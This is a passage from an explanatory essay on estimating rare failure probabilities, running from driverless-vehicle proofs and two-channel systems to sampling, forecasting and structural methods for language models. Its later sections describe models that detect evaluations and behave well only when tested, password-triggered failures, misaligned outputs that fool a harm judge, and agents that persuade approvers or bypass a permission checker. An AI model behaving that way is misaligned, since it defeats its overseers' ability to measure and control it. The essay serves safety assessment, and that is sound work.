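So far, the calculations have treated a proof as certain. In practice, the verifier may have a bug, the specification may omit something, or the model may not fit the real system. Let d be the engineer's probability that the proof doesn't hold for the real system, and q the failure probability if it doesn't. If the proof holds, the failure probability is wr, the residual mass times the failure rate in the residual region. Her overall probability of a failure on the next run is then

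(1 − d)wr + dq ≤ wr + dq.

Suppose her calculation gives wr = 10⁻⁹. She is 99% sure of the proof, and she has evidence that the system fails at most once in a million runs even if the proof is wrong. The total is

10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

Doubt about the proof accounts for ten elevenths of this total, so no amount of sampling in the residual region can bring the total below 10⁻⁸. She could look for more evidence that the proof is right or that q is lower. Evidence about q has to include runs in the verified region, because any failures missed by a wrong proof would be there. It should also come from the real system as far as possible, because a simulator may contain the same mistakes as the model.

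### Two channels, one of which may be perfect

The same kind of calculation can justify adding a simple backup to a complicated system. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers systems in which either of two channels can bring the system to a safe state. One of its examples is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The station's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of software, and its safety requirement allowed at most one failure in 1,000 demands. A second, much simpler system without software can also shut down the reactor.

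As with two versions of the same program, an engineer can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels to find how often both fail, because some demands are hard for both. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently within the hard demands, they fail together once in 10,000 demands, which is a hundred times the product of their failure rates.

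Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple channel. Channel A is complicated and fails on a random demand with probability p_A. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail however long it ran. Let p_B be the probability that B is not perfect. Their result is

P(both channels fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The proof has three steps:

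1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it gives no information about whether A fails on a particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

For a driverless car, A might be the main driving software and B a simple emergency brake. If A fails to avoid a collision once in 1,000 dangerous situations and B has a 1% chance of containing any fault, the bound is 10⁻⁵. The engineer could support the figure for A with about 3,000 clean runs, while supporting 10⁻⁵ by testing the whole system would take about 300,000.

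This 10⁻⁵ differs from an ordinary failure rate because the emergency brake's design is either perfect or not, and all the cars in a fleet with the same brake share any fault in it. Over a million dangerous situations, the bound allows ten failures on average. This could mean a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about a thousand, all from the same fault.

The result also requires known values of p_A and p_B, whereas an assessor has only beliefs about them, and these beliefs may be connected. If A fails during testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor should also become less confident in B. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some common cause defeats both channels:

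P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's own probabilities. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, following a limit that British nuclear regulation recommends for such claims.

| Common causes, C | A fails on a demand | B is imperfect | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |

The first row is Littlewood and Rushby's own example, and the second comes from a later summary, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*. In the last row, both channels are very good, but the common causes keep the bound at 10⁻⁵. A camera that feeds both channels, or a wrong assumption that both designs make about the road, belongs in C.

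An Airbus A340 incident in 2005 shows how such a common cause can arise. Two engines stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system rated healthier couldn't send its commands. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both control computers had failed. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the loss of both protections to one mistaken idea about how to judge a computer's health.

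The method has two further limits. First, nobody has much experience estimating the probability that a piece of software is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a well-verified channel, but even a valid proof doesn't show that the software is perfect, because the specification may be wrong. Second, a backup that can stop the system can also stop it unnecessarily. In the braking example, five of six failures are rear-end collisions after needless braking. A second braking channel wouldn't prevent any of these and could cause more. The bound covers only failures to act, so the engineer has to assess needless braking separately.

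### What official bodies ask for

Regulators of driverless vehicles now ask developers to show that their simulators are credible. In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a standard for judging whether a simulator is trustworthy enough for testing automated driving systems. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it is the first such international standard. The standard covers the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it.

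The standard is meant to help manufacturers comply with two new United Nations rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both require virtual, track and real-world tests, and evidence that the test environments are fit for purpose. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported the approval of the global regulation in June. The headline of *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, gave the required level of safety as at least that of a human driver.

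China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles that drive themselves under some conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over, but not to automated parking. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to run simulation, field and road tests and manage safety throughout a vehicle's life.

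Suppliers are already selling tools for this. The Chinese simulation company 51WORLD, in *智驾L2/L3强标实施倒计时！SimOne构建高可信准入验证体系* (2026), advertises 890 test scenarios based on a draft of the standard. Its software compares real and simulated camera images of a chequered calibration pattern, and real and simulated acceleration, braking and steering. These checks can find errors in a lens model or a brake model. They don't show that the driving software will detect a cyclist at dusk equally well in simulation and in reality. In the indoor experiments, a difference in detection changed the outcome.

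Littlewood and Rushby say that established aviation software guidelines, such as DO-178B, concentrate on whether each piece of software performs its specified functions. This is hard to check for a neural network that recognises runways, because it has no complete specification. They also cite experts from certification authorities in Europe and the Americas who recommended backing up critical software with a different or simpler design. A simple verified monitor beside a learned component would follow that advice, but the learned component would still need the new regulatory processes that Katz and colleagues expect.

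### Sifakis's objection to simulated mileage

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on model checking, doubts that simulated mileage proves anything about safety. In an interview with the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (肖, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, 2026), he said some American companies claim 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He considers such figures meaningless unless the company explains how simulated miles relate to real ones and states the weather, traffic and vehicle configuration.

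Sifakis's deeper objection is that engineers have no theory of coverage for driverless cars, meaning a way to show that their tests include every possible dangerous situation. Such theories exist for conventional software. Without one for driverless cars, he argues, there is no scientific basis for saying that a robotaxi is safe. He would verify each of about 15 driving manoeuvres separately and then their combinations, which is harder. He advises Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing robotaxis in a similar way, so he has an interest in the approach he recommends.

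A mileage figure alone proves little. A fleet that had police-reportable crashes at the rate the insurance institute found for Waymo's driverless cars would have about 13,000 in 10 billion miles. A simulator that produced none over that distance would almost certainly be easier than real traffic, so the perfect record would be a reason to distrust the simulator.

Developers answer that simulation is only one part of the evidence. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British developer that contributed to the new ISO standard, told Highways News that simulation is "at the core of any credible safety case" and that a common standard will build trust in its results. Another standard, ISO 34505:2025, partly addresses the coverage problem. *我国牵头制定！这一自动驾驶新国际标准正式发布* (天天值得买, 2026) reports that the standard sets out how to rate test scenarios by frequency, complexity and danger, and how to derive test cases from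 them. However, these ratings don't show whether any scenarios are missing.

A stronger, statistical reply to Sifakis is that engineers need complete coverage to show that no failure is possible, but not to show that failures are rare. Random samples of real driving include hazards that nobody has listed, in proportion to how often they occur. Real mileage can therefore support an estimate of the crash rate without any theory of coverage, at least for the places and software versions sampled. Simulated mileage can't do this by itself, because a simulator produces only the situations that its builders or their data put into it.

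## Rare failures of language models and software agents

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies use these models as chatbots and as software agents that run commands, edit files and make payments. Because the models are used so heavily, even an extremely rare failure can happen every day. If a model answers a million prompts a day and one answer in a million is harmful, it produces one harmful answer a day on average.

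Chance enters in two places. Users send different prompts, and the model draws each token at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Let h(c) be the probability that one answer to prompt c is harmful. The failure probability is then

p = E[h(c)],

averaged over the nominal distribution of prompts. Some methods estimate h(c) for a single prompt, and others estimate how risk varies across prompts.

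### Many answers to one prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. They first generated one answer per request by always choosing the most likely token. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request, and a second model judged which answers were harmful.

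| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never failed. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

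Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time. Their proposal distribution was an unsafe version of the same model, made by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal values to make refusals less likely. After a set number of tokens, the proposal can switch back to the original model, so all later factors in the importance weight equal 1. They used the cross-entropy method to choose the steering strength and the switching point.

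The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴, whereas 500 direct samples would usually contain no harmful answer. But the comparison excluded every request for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence of the method's accuracy much below 10⁻⁴, where the method would be most useful.

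Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, and used the copy as the proposal. They needed events whose true probability they could check, so most of their tests asked whether a particular token appears anywhere in a short text. For such an event,

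p = E[Σ P(token comes next | text so far)],

where the sum runs over the steps before the token first appears. If the model gives the token a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at each of 50 steps, a single text yields an estimate of 10⁻⁹, although the token never appeared. Counting appearances would take about 10¹¹ texts for a 10% relative error.

For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the new method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. Its estimates were still imprecise. With 128 texts per estimate on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters), typically 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The larger model tested had 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

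Yang and colleagues also warn that the importance weights can look normal even when the proposal misses entire ways the event can happen. The braking engineer had the same problem with the second tail, and it is probably worse for text because the same harmful content can take a vast number of forms.

Other methods sample without a separate proposal distribution. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative of multilevel splitting. It draws only from the original model but repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers whose internal signals suggest that the event is near. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes random edits to an answer and accepts or rejects each one. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this editing method never produced an event with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

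### Searching over prompts and extrapolating from activations

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a model outputs a given token on random prompts, when it always chooses its most likely token. The models were small, with one, two or four layers, and the prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times.

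Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that searched for prompts leading to the token. A third extrapolated from the model's activations, its internal values just before it chooses a token. It split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Suppose the token comes out only if both parts are unusually large, and each is large for one prompt in 1,000. Among 10,000 prompts, about ten have a large first part and about ten have a large second part. Combining every first part with every second part gives 100 million artificial activations, of which about 100 produce the token, so the estimate is one in a million. Direct sampling with the same 10,000 prompts would probably never have produced the token. But if the two parts are never large together in real activations, the true probability is zero.

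Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by this extrapolation, and both outperformed direct sampling. The reference values were rough for the rarest events because they came from 4.3 billion random prompts, which would include a one-in-a-billion event only about four times.

The ranking of the methods depends on how one weighs errors. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the search for prompts often finds none for the rarest tokens and so returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead applied multilevel splitting to the activations. This clearly beat the older extrapolation on the one- and four-layer models when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about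 equally. When they penalised underestimates much more, extrapolation could win because it tends to overestimate. A safety assessor might reasonably prefer that bias if it is reliable, but it is not guaranteed to persist in another model.

### Forecasting from a small test to wide use

A developer may test 1,000 prompts and then receive a billion. The most dangerous of the billion will probably be much worse than anything in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how much worse. They measure h(c) for each test prompt, take the ten highest values, and fit a straight line to

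−ln(−ln h)

against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a line like this for many distributions.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln h by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has h = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has h = 10⁻⁴. Then −ln h falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. The forecast h is 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 (−ln h = 6.1) and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

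Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models, with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest h among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler forecast, which fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts, was off by a factor of about 250 on average and too low 72% of the time.

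To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. Importance sampling could replace this measure. Angell and colleagues estimated h for 7,725 rewordings of their requests and used 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were good, but the split was random, so many of the remaining prompts must have been rewordings of requests already in the 30%.

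The forecasts in Jones and colleagues' experiments covered at most about a thousandfold increase in scale. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires extending the line by a factor of a million, with no direct way to check that it stays straight.

### Compact proofs

Formal verification of a language model has to cover an enormous number of inputs. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of only ten tokens. A proof can't check them one by one, and earlier examples showed that general network verifiers quickly lose precision.

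*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shortens the proof by first working out how the network does its task. The networks were single-layer transformers with only attention, the part that moves information between tokens. Their task was to return the largest number in a short list. If a researcher can show that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it, the proof can treat whole families of lists together. The proof guarantees a lower limit on the network's accuracy. Better explanations of how the network works gave shorter proofs and tighter limits.

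The main obstacle was small, patternless deviations from the explanation. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all shift the output in the same direction. If 100 deviations can each shift the output by 0.01 either way, the proof must allow for a shift of 1, although independent random deviations would typically add up to only about 0.1. These allowances compound with more layers.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites follow-up papers from 2024 and 2025, treats compact proofs as a way to score explanations of networks, since an explanation that supports a short, tight proof has probably captured something real. This is useful, but it is far from proving that fewer than one in a million of a chatbot's answers are harmful.

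### Estimates from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind Wu and Hilton's paper, now works on estimates that use a network's structure without proving anything. Its article *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. If an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. According to the article, estimating this takes about three million samples, enough to see each condition about once. A 10% relative error would take closer to a billion, compared with 10²⁰ by direct sampling.

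As with programs written by separate teams, the estimate is far too low if the conditions share a common cause. A proof would have to rule out such a cause. The Alignment Research Center instead conjectures that whenever such an estimate is wrong, some structure in the network explains the error, and that an algorithm can account for this structure once someone has found it. Given a suitable explanation of the network, the center expects the estimate to be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

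So far it has tested the idea on networks with random weights. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For instance, if the input z to a ReLU neuron follows N(0,1), the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without running the network. The next layer adds up many such outputs, so its inputs are roughly normal again, and the algorithm tracks how they deviate from a normal distribution.

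*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) sets out the theory and the experiments. The Alignment Research Center reports in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the best versions of the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. For rare events, the relative error was sometimes below 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with similar computation. The programs often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised them for the hardware.

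A random network can't have learned to misbehave, because it has learned nothing, but in a trained network the patterns that the algorithm ignores may be the ones that matter. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, reports that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding such patterns and using them in an estimate. The approach is still a research programme, and an assessor can't yet use it on a real model.

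### What differs from vehicles

There is no agreed nominal distribution of prompts, whereas an engineer can record traffic and expect next month's to look similar. Developers have logs of past use, but people change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and a new tool can create a kind of use that no log contains. Small changes in wording can also change h greatly. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated h at 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for Phi-4. The most harmful of 25 rewordings, none designed to defeat the safety training, had h = 0.19. An estimate of p therefore depends on how often people choose each wording.

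Some users also look for failures on purpose. If h = 10⁻⁴, a user who runs the same prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and a user who finds a prompt that fails more often can share it. To assess deliberate misuse, a developer needs to know how many attempts a determined person would need with the best prompt they can find, rather than the average failure rate over ordinary prompts. This requires both falsification, to search for such prompts, and estimation, to measure how often they produce harmful answers.

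Harm is much harder to specify than a collision. Many of these studies avoid the problem by counting a particular token or a fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues instead use another model to judge harm, but when harm is rare, the judge's false flags can far outnumber the harmful answers. If one answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, about 999 of every 1,000 flags are false. Importance sampling would then give a precise estimate of how often the judge flags answers rather than how often answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues also note that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that the judge misses.

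Finally, a language model may respond to signs that it is being tested, whereas a car's brakes work the same way on a test track as on the road. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that behaves well only when it detects such signs. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models can distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Given one example from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This shows an ability to recognise tests, but not that models behave worse outside them.

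If a model did both, the effect on a safety claim could be large. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 uses that look real, never fails when it recognises a test, and recognises 99% of tests. The measured failure rate would be 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times too low, and more test runs would make that figure more precise without correcting it. Steering the model's answers wouldn't necessarily help, because the importance weights make the result an estimate of how the unsteered model behaves on the test prompt.

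Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophe over a distribution of prompts wide enough to include every prompt the model could receive in use. But the failure might be triggered only by something practically impossible to find, such as a password. Every search for prompts would then give an estimate of zero. This is the main argument for estimating the probability from the model's structure, which doesn't require an example of the failure.

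### Proving the software around the model

The most practical combination today is to prove properties of the ordinary software around a model and to sample the model itself. Suppose an agent maintains a company's database, and every command it issues passes through a short permission checker. An engineer can prove that the checker never allows a deletion without a person's approval, whatever text the model produces. The proof covers every prompt, including an attacker's, so it needs no nominal distribution. It also holds if the model recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

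The remaining failures are wrongful deletions that a person approves. Suppose the agent requests a wrongful deletion in one of every 10,000 tasks, and people approve 1% of these requests, so that p = 10⁻⁶. Sampling the whole process directly would take about 100 million tasks to estimate p with a 10% relative error. Measuring the two rates separately, each to within 10%, takes about a million tasks and 10,000 reviewed requests. The reviewers have to see the agent's own wrongful requests and explanations, because a persuasive explanation could raise the approval rate well above 1%. A million tasks would produce only about 100 such requests, so the engineer would have to steer the model to generate the rest and then reweight the results.

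If every dangerous command begins with a particular token, she can also read the model's probability for that token at each step, as in Yang and colleagues' formula, instead of waiting for the command to appear. Better still, the surrounding software can block the token, so that the command's probability is zero. Wu and Hilton say that single-token events are an unrealistic test of their methods, partly because such filtering is easy.

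The proof covers only what passes through the checker. An agent that can write and run its own programs might reach the database by another route, so the engineer also has to prove that no other route exists, for example by proving that only the checker holds the database password. A permission checker cannot prevent harm from the text itself, such as dangerous medical advice. For those failures, the developer can only use sampling, which relies on a fallible judge and an uncertain distribution of prompts.
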